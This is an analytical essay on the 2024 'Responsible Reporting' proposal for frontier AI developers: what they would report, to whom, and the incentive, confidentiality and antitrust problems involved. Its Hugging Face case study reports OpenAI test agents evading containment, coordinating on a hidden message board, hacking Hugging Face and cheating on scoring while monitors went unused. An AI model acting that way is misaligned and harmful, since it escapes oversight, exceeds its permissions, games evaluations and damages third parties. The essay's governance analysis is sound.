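# The 2024 "Responsible Reporting" proposal for frontier AI developers

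## Why the authors wanted developers to report, and what existed in 2024

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and eight co-authors, proposes that developers of the most capable AI models tell governments, other developers and outside experts what they know about the models' dangers. Governments would receive the most information, including details of how developers train their models. Other developers and the experts would receive only the information about risks, harms and safeguards. The paper appeared as a preprint in April 2024 and in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society that October.

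In this debate, a frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose AI model that could pose severe risks to public safety. A developer is an organisation that builds such models, whether or not it sells access to them. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or gained access it should not have had, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An example of a near miss is a model writing working malware for a user whose account the developer closes before the user can deploy it.

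Google DeepMind, a company subject to such reporting, had a part in the proposal's design. Kolt listed the University of Toronto as an affiliation but did the work at Google DeepMind, which also employed co-authors Joslyn Barnhart and Mikel Rodriguez. Anderljung and Lennart Heim listed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The other five came from universities and policy institutes.

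### What developers know and governments do not

Developers have access to a model long before anyone else, and they know what data went into it, what their tests found and what users try to do with it. Officials mostly rely on what developers choose to publish. Kolt and colleagues call this an information deficit and contrast it with other industries. Aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products so that they can judge the effect on consumers and markets. Kolt and colleagues argue that without something comparable, policymakers cannot assess a frontier model's risks for themselves.

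"Responsible Reporting" cites the EU's AI Act as an example of regulators caught off guard, because its early drafts did not address foundation models (models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks). The example is slightly awkward, since OpenAI had published GPT-3, a foundation model, in 2020, almost a year before the European Commission's first draft of April 2021. The drafters probably lacked expertise or attention more than access to information, which is all a reporting scheme supplies. The paper acknowledges this problem. It calls for any government body that receives reports to have the technical competence to understand them, and describes that capacity as a "muscle" that governments have yet to grow.

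### Three goals, and what each depends on

One of the paper's three goals for reporting is awareness of risks. A failure at one developer may well recur at another, so a record of the first could help prevent the second, provided the failures are similar enough for the lesson to carry over. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, Sean McGregor (2026) likewise argues, from experience as founder of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, that companies without a shared record of failures keep repeating mistakes. But McGregor also stresses how little some AI failures have in common. In one case, a system mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate; in another, fraudsters used face-swapping to get past a financial identity check. Lessons are more likely to carry over between frontier models, since a small number of developers build similar products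 by similar methods.

The next goal is better industry practice, which reporting could serve in two ways. A developer that hears a rival's model shows a dangerous new capability might test its own model for the same capability and revise its safety policy. Reporting could also put pressure on less cautious developers, who have a reason to spend more on safety if outsiders can check what they say about it. This pressure works only if someone is competent to do the checking and if looking careless has consequences for the developer.

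The last goal, regulatory visibility, is to keep government informed. If a developer reports that a new model has unexpected biological or cyber capabilities, national-security specialists could propose further tests or new rules. The report can reduce risk only if it reaches people who understand it while there is still time to act, and if they or their colleagues have the legal authority to do so.

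These goals conflict more than the paper acknowledges. Learning requires candour, because the most useful report is a detailed account of something that went wrong. Pressure gives developers a reason to leave those details out.

### Whether reporting discourages testing

Kolt and colleagues suggest that a legal duty to report the results of safety evaluations could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. In their list of obstacles, they concede that the same duty may deter some developers from conducting rigorous tests. They offer no data on which effect is larger.

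The discouraging effect arises because a bad test result is written evidence that the company knew about a danger, and that evidence can end up in court if harm follows. McGregor says companies do not share incidents for a similar reason, because a written record of harms may be open to discovery, the procedure by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The threat has grown since 2024. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand other suits waiting on the outcome.

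McGregor's account deserves some weight because McGregor has spent eight years trying to get companies to contribute this kind of record. But it concerns writing down harms and is not evidence that companies test less. McGregor adds that many firms still collect much the same information under milder names, such as user complaints and bug reports. Fear of legal consequences may therefore change what companies call their records more than what they find out, which would be bad for a reporting scheme but less bad for safety inside the company.

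President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was the main source of American reporting duties when the paper appeared. Developers had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that they did not have to perform specific evaluations or report when particular capabilities emerged. A developer that had run no test on biological weapons therefore had no result to report.

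One fix is to require developers to run the tests as well as report the results. A weaker one is to make them list the tests they skipped, so that officials at least know what is missing. Without either requirement, the claim that reporting makes developers more careful depends on their finding a missing result more embarrassing than a bad one. That seems plausible for the leading developers, which already published some safety results in 2024 and would attract questions if they stopped, but much less so for a newcomer with no such record.

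### The aviation precedent

Aviation found a partial answer to this problem decades ago, and Kolt and colleagues cite its reporting norms as something for the AI industry to move towards. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can confidentially report near misses and their own errors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before sharing anything, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. McGregor attributes the success of aviation reporting to this blameless approach, in which people report failures because they trust that the purpose is to prevent future failures.

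Near misses are valuable because they are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. They are also the events outsiders are least likely to hear about unless someone volunteers them, so the aviation record supports the idea that protection brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden.

The aviation model applies only partly to AI developers. Pilots mainly fear punishment by the FAA, which can promise leniency. Developers also fear lawsuits and the reactions of customers and competitors, and an agency alone cannot protect them from those. Pilots also report to NASA, which has no power to punish them, while Kolt and colleagues want developers to report under their own names to government bodies with the authority to act on the reports.

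### What existed in 2024

The closest thing to a shared record was the AI Incident Database. McGregor began work on it in late 2018, first with the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and civil society groups, and later through a separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative. By 2024 it held more than 2,000 reports. According to Kolt and colleagues, it covered only tangible harms from systems already in use, left out near misses and vulnerabilities, and gave comparatively little attention to catastrophic risks. Outsiders compiling a catalogue could hardly capture many more near misses, since those inside a company usually leave no public trace. McGregor had planned for companies and governments to collect and share their own records, but wrote that by June 2026 this had not happened as hoped.

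Developers had also made promises that nobody could enforce. In July 2023 several leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to report their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to help third parties find and report vulnerabilities. Some developers separately promised the UK government early or priority access to models for safety research. Charlie Bullock (2024) observes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that such commitments oblige companies to share only what they want, when they want. Bullock wrote this for the Institute for Law & AI, with which Kolt is affiliated.

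Biden's order was binding. Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War era that lets the president demand information from industry for the national defence. The text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on three subjects:

- current and planned training of powerful "dual-use" models, and the security around it;
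- who owns and holds the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company did to meet its safety objectives.

The duty applied at first to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Kolt and colleagues write "genetic" sequence data, which is narrower, because biological sequences include proteins. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report it. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

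The order was fairly narrow compared with the 2024 proposal. Reports went only to the federal government, so developers learned nothing from one another's reports. The three subjects did not include incidents or near misses. Kolt and colleagues complained that the order did not specify exactly what a report must contain or what form it must take, and they proposed their own categories of information partly to fill that gap.

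The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls at the Commerce Department, began with a one-off mandatory survey of selected companies on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. BIS promised to treat the answers as confidential. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It also noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the rule was aimed mostly at the next generation of models.

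Bullock found no leading developer opposed to mandatory reporting itself, though Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted BIS to ask only standardised questions relevant to national security. Bullock thought the rule, with civil and criminal penalties behind it, would probably survive unless the next administration scrapped it.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new administration. This halted the safety and transparency requirements immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). But many rules that the order had called for stayed in place until the responsible agencies rescinded them, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) noted that February. The BIS reporting rule was only a draft. The Commerce Department's regulatory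 agenda still had it at the "final rule stage" in September 2025, according to the list that accompanies Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), but that listing did not require anyone to report. In June 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409 asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before wider release, though they were free to decline, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

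## What developers would report, and who would receive it

Biden's executive order left the contents of a report vague, but Kolt and colleagues sort what a developer knows about its models into three categories and name the recipients for each.

| Category | What developers would report | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Architecture, computing power, training data, human feedback and reward functions; upcoming training runs; current and expected uses | Governments only |
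| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as deception or help with weapons | Governments, other developers, independent domain experts |
| Mitigations | Alignment techniques, safeguards against misuse, monitoring; security standards, screening of staff and customers, audits | Governments, other developers, independent domain experts |

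Kolt and colleagues propose what they call differential disclosure, in which different recipients get different parts of the same safety information. Competitors would not receive development information, because much of it is commercially sensitive. Independent domain experts are specialists in academia and civil society. A reward function is the rule that scores a model's behaviour during training, and alignment techniques are methods for getting a model to behave as its developer intends.

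A government body that received a report could ask the developer for more detail before deciding what to do. The experts would advise governments and developers and help governments decide what reports should contain.

Under mitigations, developers would also describe cases in which their internal safety procedures failed, or in which they never adopted them.

### The cybersecurity and biosecurity examples

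Two appendices show what these categories might contain. In cybersecurity, only governments would learn where a developer's training data centres are and which known flaws remain in the software it uses. All three groups would receive the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), reports of incidents in which a model helped someone get into a network without permission, and any evidence that a model can copy itself.

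In biosecurity, developers would give only governments a full list of the biology papers, laboratory protocols and datasets in the training data. They would tell all three groups whether a model can explain how to obtain or make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. They would also report how much help the model gives beyond existing tools, since a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger. Finally, they would describe how they check the identity of users who want access to the riskiest biological functions.

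### Where the categories overlap

Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, using alignment techniques as an example. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is both a safeguard and a product improvement. They say it is unclear whether competitors and outside experts should receive such information, although their table lists a "detailed explanation of alignment techniques" among the things everyone receives.

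"Responsible Reporting" offers appendices in place of a precise definition, but the appendices are imprecise too. Developers would report evaluations of a model's general biological skill, including experimental design and knowledge of laboratory procedures, only to governments, while results of biological risk evaluations would go to everyone. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can correct mistakes in a protocol for growing a virus. The test measures both laboratory skill and risk, so the developer could report it under either category. A developer that doesn't want to inform its competitors would have a reason to classify it as a skills test.

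Training data has a similar problem. Only governments would see the full list of biology sources, but everyone would learn which dual-use papers (those with both beneficial and dangerous uses) the developer chose to include or leave out. In cybersecurity, only governments would receive the list of known software flaws, but everyone would receive the results of vulnerability scans, which also list software flaws. This mistake could be dangerous, because an unrepaired flaw might help a thief steal the model.

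A rule for borderline cases could fix some of this. For example, developers could tell everyone that a model has a dangerous ability but give only governments the details of how they tested it. Software flaws would need a stricter rule, at least until someone repairs them. Kolt and colleagues propose no such rule, so each developer would have to decide borderline cases for itself.

### When a report is due

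The proposal has a larger gap on timing. Kolt and colleagues ask whether a report should be due a set number of days before or after a model's release, or when the model crosses some threshold of capability or risk. They also ask whether governments should receive reports before other recipients. They answer neither question, and say only that a working scheme would need clear and flexible answers.

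A deadline tied to release is easy to check, but it misses models that a company uses only internally. A capability threshold is more closely related to the danger, but it is harder to define, as the authors note, and it depends on the developer having run the right test.

Incidents need a separate rule because they don't happen on a schedule. The deadline could run from the event, from when an employee notices something odd, or from when the company understands what happened. In the Hugging Face case described below, almost eight weeks passed between when the first of OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission and when OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked another firm.

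### Which government body could receive the reports

Kolt and colleagues want any government recipient to have four qualities:

- information security, so that it can protect what it receives;
- technical competence, so that it can understand the reports;
- governance capacity, meaning the resources and legal authority to respond;
- independence, meaning the motivation to respond systematically and impartially.

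"Responsible Reporting" suggests that different agencies might handle different subjects. For example, cybersecurity reports might go to a cybersecurity agency. The first U.S. body it names is the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was more optimistic, pointing out that the center stayed inside NIST and describing its core mission as unchanged. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred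 term for AI.

The centre has technical competence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. But the centre is small, receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. It has lost staff and has no permanent leader. One director lasted days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

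The centre's governance capacity is weaker. NIST says the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and helps with voluntary standards, but mentions no power to demand information or stop a release. If a report revealed something alarming, the centre would need to persuade the developer to act or find another agency with the authority to intervene. Little public evidence shows whether its information security is strong or weak.

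Independence is the most doubtful of the four. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither story gives an example of an altered finding.

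Kolt and colleagues list the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, both part of the White House, as suitable recipients, so they evidently did not think that working for the president disqualified a body from receiving reports. A more serious problem than ties to the White House is that a recipient can change after a developer has started trusting it. If a company had given its training plans to the AI Safety Institute in 2024, two years later those plans would have been held by an organisation with a new name, an acting director and an informal line to the White House. The four criteria describe a body at one moment, and the proposal has no rule for what happens to old reports when that body changes.

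### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 shows how the categories would work. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym and weaker safeguards than its public products have. The models ran as agents, carrying out long series of actions by themselves. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and, in these tests, apart from one another. They got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets.

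The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

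The dates of the Hugging Face incident matter for any reporting rule. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. On 5 July the company's security team responded to an outage that the agents had caused, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Testing resumed, and the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

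Sorted by the 2024 categories, the main facts would have gone to these recipients:

| Fact | Category | Recipients under the proposal | When OpenAI made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training plans for the internal model behind most of the attack | Development and deployment | Governments only | 26 August, in outline |
| Agents' forbidden internet access in May | Risks and harms | All three groups | 5 August |
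| The break-in at Hugging Face | Risks and harms | All three groups | 21 July |
| The models' ability to find and combine unknown software flaws | Risks and harms | All three groups | 21 July |
| OpenAI's failure to run its reasoning monitors on these tests | Mitigations | All three groups | 26 August |
| Signs that training had encouraged cheating | Unclear | Unclear | 26 August |

For other developers, the most valuable fact in the table may be that OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the message board. A competitor could act on both findings without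 learning anything about how OpenAI builds its models. It could extend its monitoring to internal tests and give agents a way to stop when a task looks impossible.

It is harder to decide who should be told about causes in training. OpenAI found that forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had then reinforced them. Kolt and colleagues want incident records to include causes, but they also say that an incident report would leave out training methods, which only governments would receive. Other developers would then learn what the agents did but not how training contributed to it, which is the part most likely to apply to them because they train their models in similar ways. OpenAI's public summary suggests a workable compromise, since it describes the kind of behaviour that training reinforced without publishing the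 training methods in full.

Outside experts would face the same restriction. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Under the 2024 proposal, the experts would not have the information to do either.

Even so, the July case is good evidence for including experts. OpenAI (2026) first wrote that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce valid answers within hours of setting up the message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that their cheating would pass. This changes the lesson for other developers, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason to attack.

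However, METR's access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could redact anything not already public. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that worry about discouraging future invitations affected some of its editing decisions. Routinely sending incident reports to experts would reduce that pressure.

The case also shows that a rule's trigger can determine whether a developer has to report. A deadline tied to release would have produced no report, because OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack. A rule that counted any forbidden internet access as an incident, and started the deadline when an employee noticed it, could have produced a report about six weeks before the break-in. But that rule would also produce many reports. According to a state lawsuit described in *California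 sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company refused to provide detailed information about all of them. An agency with $10 million a year might struggle to read that many reports from several developers, let alone investigate them.

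It is unclear when OpenAI first told the federal government about the incident. Its statement of 21 July mentions contact with Hugging Face and the maker of the flawed software, but not with any government agency. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. California said the incident fell below the threshold of its reporting law, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

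### The victim and the public

The 2024 proposal does not require anyone to notify the victim of an incident. Hugging Face would receive a report only if it took part as a developer or an expert, and the report might not name the developer involved. A company in its position needs to know who got in, which systems they reached and which passwords or keys they took. OpenAI told Hugging Face, which had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. But the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of affected services directly. Some of those owners may have had no other way to find out. A duty to warn victims would be simple to add to the proposal, and it would not require developers to reveal anything about how they train their models.

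The proposal also doesn't include a report to the public, beyond what developers already choose to publish. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a break-in can help the next attacker. But OpenAI's competitors, and apparently OpenAI itself, got their first warning from a statement that Hugging Face published on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

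## Confidentiality, reciprocity and voluntary participation

Kolt and colleagues give four reasons why a developer might keep its safety information to itself. A report could reveal trade secrets to competitors, damage the developer's reputation by disclosing an incident, or help someone sue the developer. A developer that reports while its rivals stay silent also takes these risks alone.

For a voluntary scheme, "Responsible Reporting" proposes differential disclosure to protect trade secrets, anonymized reporting to protect reputations, and reciprocity and a refundable deposit to encourage rivals to join. It proposes no voluntary protection from lawsuits, because only the law can create a safe harbor (a rule that would protect companies from specified liability in return for reporting).

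### Protecting trade secrets

Differential disclosure applies within a single incident as well as between categories. A competitor would learn about the hazardous use, but nothing about the model's design. A developer could also share information selectively within government, for example by describing a dangerous biological capability to a biosecurity agency rather than to every agency in the scheme.

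This hides how a developer built its model but not what the model can do. A company that learns that a rival's model can find unknown software flaws by itself also learns that this is possible, and may spend more to achieve it. Kolt and colleagues cite descriptions of new capabilities and logs of real incidents as examples of commercially sensitive information, yet competitors would receive some of both. Kolt and colleagues also want developers to document their safety tests with the underlying code and data. Good tests are expensive to build, and a rival could use them to improve its own products.

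The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has tried a similar division for information from biological safety tests, sorting it into three tiers by who should see it (*Annual Report FY24 FY25*, 2025). It did this to limit information hazards, where true information helps someone cause harm, and attention hazards, where publicity points people towards a danger they might have overlooked. Unlike the 2024 proposal, the Forum's scheme covers what developers should tell the general public.

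### Hiding who reported

Under anonymized reporting, competitors and experts would receive potentially damaging reports without the developer's name. Government bodies with good enough security would see the name. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, would call this confidential rather than anonymous, because in an anonymous system only the reporter knows who filed the report. (Lennart Heim also co-wrote the 2024 proposal.)

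Kolt and colleagues admit that readers may be able to identify a developer, for instance from the tests it ran. The small size of the industry makes this easier. Aviation's reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975, so one pilot's report is hard to trace. If six developers took part in an AI scheme, each would know that any report it hadn't written came from one of the other five.

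The documentation template in "Responsible Reporting" makes it harder to keep developers anonymous. It calls for incident records that include the "actors involved", the causes and the response. Those actors might include a customer widely known to use one company's models, which would reveal the developer. The obvious fix is to keep a full record for government and an edited one for everyone else. NASA does the editing in aviation, but Kolt and colleagues don't say who would do it for AI. The editor would face hard choices, because the details that identify a developer are often the ones its competitors need to avoid the same failure. Competitors also couldn't question the developer unless the editor passed their questions on.

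Sending the name only to government does not guarantee that it stays there, either. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked Congress to clarify when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies volunteer to agencies. He made the request in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), his June testimony to a House subcommittee.

### What reciprocity rewards

Only developers that contribute reports would receive reports from others. Kolt and colleagues expect this to attract developers and to stop them from benefiting without contributing.

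A made-up example shows where the incentive is weak. Suppose three developers each know some safety lessons that the others don't. A lesson is worth one unit to each developer that receives it. The developer that shares it loses either 0.5 or 0.8 units through reduced advantage and embarrassment.

| Developer | Lessons it shares | Lessons it receives | Net gain at a cost of 0.5 | Net gain at a cost of 0.8 |
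|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 7 | 2 | −1 |
| Medium | 5 | 12 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Small | 2 | 15 | 14 | 13.4 |

The large developer gains least because it shares the most lessons and receives the fewest. At the higher cost, it would do better to stay out. The medium developer would then receive two lessons and share five at a cost of 4 units, so it would leave too, and the small developer would have nobody to trade with.

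Developers also have an incentive to share very little, since Kolt and colleagues set no minimum. At the lower cost, the large developer could raise its gain from 2 to 6.5 by sharing one lesson instead of ten, provided the others kept sharing everything. If all three shared only one lesson each, each would gain 1.5, which is less than any of them gains when everyone shares in full. Requiring a certain number of reports wouldn't fix this, because developers could submit trivial ones. A quality standard would help only if someone knew what each developer was holding back.

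The example leaves out some reasons for a leading developer to share. Attackers who defeat one company's safeguards may try the same method on others, so even a small company's warning can be valuable. An accident at one company can also lead to new rules for all of them. These common interests seem strongest for outside threats and weakest for a developer's own mistakes.

Reciprocity also denies warnings to developers that don't join, and they may need them most. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies. Under strict reciprocity, a developer that shares nothing would receive no warnings, and the public would bear some of the harm if that developer repeated a known mistake. An exception for urgent warnings would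 weaken the incentive to join, but is probably worth having.

### The refundable bond

Developers could also jointly promise in advance to take part. Kolt and colleagues suggest backing the promise with something like a bond. Each developer would pay a sum before joining and get it back in stages, as long as it participates in good faith.

The incentive to report shrinks with each repayment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer pays in $100 million and gets $25 million back at the end of each year. It has $100 million at stake in the first year, $75 million in the second, $50 million in the third, $25 million in the fourth and nothing after that. Now suppose that reporting an embarrassing incident would cost it $60 million in lost business. If staying silent meant certain loss of the remaining deposit, the developer would report the incident in the first two years but hide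 it later, when its models would probably be more capable. If it had only a one-in-five chance of getting caught, its expected loss in the first year would be $20 million, so it would have a financial reason to stay silent from the start.

A constant deposit, repaid only when a developer leaves, would work better. It would need a waiting period, or a developer with bad news could leave and collect its money. Someone would also have to judge good faith, which is difficult without access to the developer's internal records. A deposit large enough to worry Google could keep a small developer out, unless the sum depended on revenue.

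Kolt and colleagues give no example of such a bond in use, and the Forum mentions no deposit in its accounts of its information-sharing agreement. The bond has probably not been put into practice.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

That agreement is the closest real counterpart to the voluntary scheme. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from 28 March 2025, all its member companies had signed. The six are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three categories of information:

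- flaws in models and their safeguards, including jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to bypass its safety rules);
- threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development or cyberattacks.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, lists the nine uses it permits, all for safety or security, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. Kolt and colleagues propose restricting what competitors see, but not how they use it. Limits on use are a sensible addition, though hard to enforce once a rival's engineers know what a model can do.

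The three categories are narrower than the 2024 proposal's and do not clearly include failures of a company's internal procedures. OpenAI's failure to run its monitors on the tests behind the Hugging Face incident might therefore fall outside the agreement.

Kolt and colleagues leave antitrust law off their list of problems. Competitors that discuss their models' capabilities could end up coordinating their products, and a joint decision to delay a dangerous model would restrict competition even if the motive was safety. The Forum says its arrangements ensure that members comply with antitrust law, but Meserole still asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share. Two weeks later, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed an exemption for companies that exchange information in good faith and exclusively to reduce AI security risks. The exemption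 would also cover joint delays to a release if the companies notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing beforehand. Companies would have to prove their good faith if someone sued, and price-fixing would stay illegal.

The agreement has no government recipient, which is its biggest difference from the proposal. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to include governments. Meserole pointed out that many developers have separate voluntary channels to the US government, including with what was then CAISI.

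The Forum had also planned a trial with developers that are not members. As of 10 September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no further update on information sharing. A month later the White House began setting up its own channel, after Anthropic reported that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) connected the new demand for reports to Anthropic's disclosures. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. Anthropic had taken the risk of reporting first and alone. Demanding reports from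 every developer removes some of that disadvantage, but companies may also learn that a voluntary report can bring new obligations.

### Evidence that the agreement works

The Frontier Model Forum has published very little about results. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members had successfully shared information of the kinds listed above, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to support their safety work. In May, the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and credited the sharing with concrete improvements at member companies. It did not say how many reports there had been or describe any particular flaw that a member had fixed because of one.

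The Future of Life Institute said the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. In December 2025, nine months after the agreement, Anthropic's Logan Graham told lawmakers that companies needed channels to share information with one another, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. Graham may have meant channels to a wider group, but the request was odd coming from a member if the existing channel was working well.

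Some secrecy makes sense because a list of flaws could help attackers, but a simple count of reports would not. Aviation can offer much better evidence of how often incidents are reported. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems.

The clearest known use of the Forum also protects its members' profits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors extracting results from their models. Meserole gives a safety reason for doing so, since a model trained on another's outputs can gain its abilities without its safeguards. But the three companies face common competitors here, so this is weak evidence that any of them would tell the others about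 its own failures.

### Whether reports should be public

Confidential reports prevent the public from checking on the companies or the officials who are supposed to oversee them. If a developer told CAISSI about a near miss and CAISSI did nothing, nobody else might ever know. Officials have their own reasons to prefer confidentiality. Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid seeking incident reports that could make them look bad.

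The Forum replies that publicity makes companies less candid. It argues that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, and that companies will share less if taking part triggers a duty to report to regulators. The Forum represents companies that would have to make those reports, but the success of aviation's confidential system gives its argument some independent support.

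Confidentiality alone is not enough, though. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system, including having NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where competition discourages sharing. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

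Public disclosure has helped the industry learn too. Zaheed Kara observes in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face attack became public, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other companies that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A confidential warning might have prompted the same searches at companies that received it, but it would not have helped those outside the scheme.

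A partial compromise would be to publish how many reports arrive, what kinds of failure they describe and what the recipients do about them. Outsiders could then judge whether officials were doing their job, but they still couldn't judge a particular company without a report that named it.

### Separate systems for learning and accountability

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their comparison suggests that a single system will struggle both to teach safety lessons and to hold companies accountable. Systems that try to do both are rare, because the two aims usually call for opposite designs. Accountability does have its own benefits. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general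 reduced identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%.

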